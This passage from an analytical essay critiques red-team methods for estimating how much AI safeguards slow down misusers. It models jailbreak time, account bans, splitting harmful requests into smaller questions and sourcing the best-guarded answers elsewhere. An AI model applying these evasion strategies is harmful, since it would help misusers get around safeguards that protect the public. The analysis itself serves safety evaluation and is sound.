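*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measures uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the AI system to their performance without it. Here the ratio would be 32 by the free team's measure and 1.6 by the restricted team's. The paper gives a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be large enough to detect.

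The free team's figure also depends on the ban evaluation. If the team spends four of its ten days working and six banned, and rivals can buy ready-made accounts immediately, the work takes 24 days and 72% of attempts succeed.

### When caution cries wolf

An upper bound can be correct and still be too high to be useful. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. If the drinks company's safeguards improved by that much, and bans and patching added nothing, the rival would need about one more working day. Her project would take 21 days instead of 20, and her chance of success would fall only from 82% to 79%. A real novice might take weeks to do what an expert did in seven hours, but the bound does not account for the difference.

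The effects of cautious choices also multiply. Suppose a novice would need 80 extra days, and that expert red teamers, free choice of order and immediate scoring each halve the measured time. The test would then measure ten days, and the company would conclude that 59% of attempts would succeed, when the true figure is about 6%.

Clymer and colleagues themselves warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies for no reason. They leave it to future work to design reliable tests that are less conservative. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by contrast, argues that overlooking a catastrophic risk is worse than raising a false alarm. This is a good reason to prefer a cautious estimate for the worst harms, but false alarms still do some harm.

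In a dispute from June 2026, a security researcher quoted by Willison described the "jailbreak" that led to an export-control ban on Claude Fable 5. She says the people who reported it had asked the model to review code for security issues, which is everyday work for anyone defending a computer system. Anthropic says more generally that many cybersecurity capabilities have both harmless and harmful uses. If the researcher is right, officials restricted a model over help that its developer may have had good reason to offer.

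One remedy would be to report both an upper bound from the expert red team and a best estimate from a second team of actual novices. The difference between the two would show how much of the upper bound comes from caution.

### Where the model breaks down

The model works badly for harms that need few requests. Suppose the rival wants only the Brindle recipe. One request takes her a fifth of a day and evasion takes ten days, for a total of 10.2 days. Everyone in the example persists for at least 14 days, so every attempt succeeds and the safeguards appear to achieve nothing. The 14-day minimum comes from the safety case, which counts only people who spend more than two weeks on an attempt, on the assumption that nobody could cause large-scale harm faster. Clymer and colleagues leave faster harms as an open question.

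The numbers used in the calculation are also very uncertain, and Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model. The factor of twenty in the example depends heavily on how patient misusers are, which nobody can observe directly. If the mean time after the first 14 days is 60 days instead of 30, the restricted test understates the risk by a factor of only 4.5. If it is 15 days, the factor is about 400. The free test gives the higher risk in every case, but the size of the error depends mostly on the experts' guess.

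Averaging across red teamers can also understate the risk. Suppose the members of a red team need 100 extra days on average, but half of them need 10 and half need 190. Putting the average into the formula gives a success rate of 3%. Calculating the rate separately gives 59% for the faster half and 0.1% for the slower half, or about 29% overall, nearly all of it from the faster half. The developer should therefore keep each red teamer's curve as well as the team's average.

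Free input fits worst with the assumption that misusers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model. Splitting a request into several questions violates this assumption. Suppose the rival divides each of her 100 requests into three questions. If the company counts these as 300 requests at five a day, it concludes that she needs 60 days and that 22% of attempts would succeed. But three short questions may take her only six minutes longer than one, which adds ten hours over all 100 requests. With that smaller delay, 79% of attempts would succeed. The company should therefore keep counting the requests on its list, and treat the time spent dividing them and assembling the answers as evasion time.

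That correction doesn't account for a rival who changes which requests she makes. One answer about the acid in all the company's drinks could fill a gap in ten recipes, so she might need fewer than 100 requests. She could also avoid the assistant where its safeguards are strongest. Suppose the safeguards do add 100 days, but ten of the requests account for 80 of them, and she can find those ten answers in a library in 15 days. She then needs 18 days for the other 90 requests, 20 days to get past their safeguards and 15 days in the library, or 53 days in all. Her chance of success is 27%, compared with 3% in the model. A free red team wouldn't reveal this, because its members can submit only what the assistant told them.
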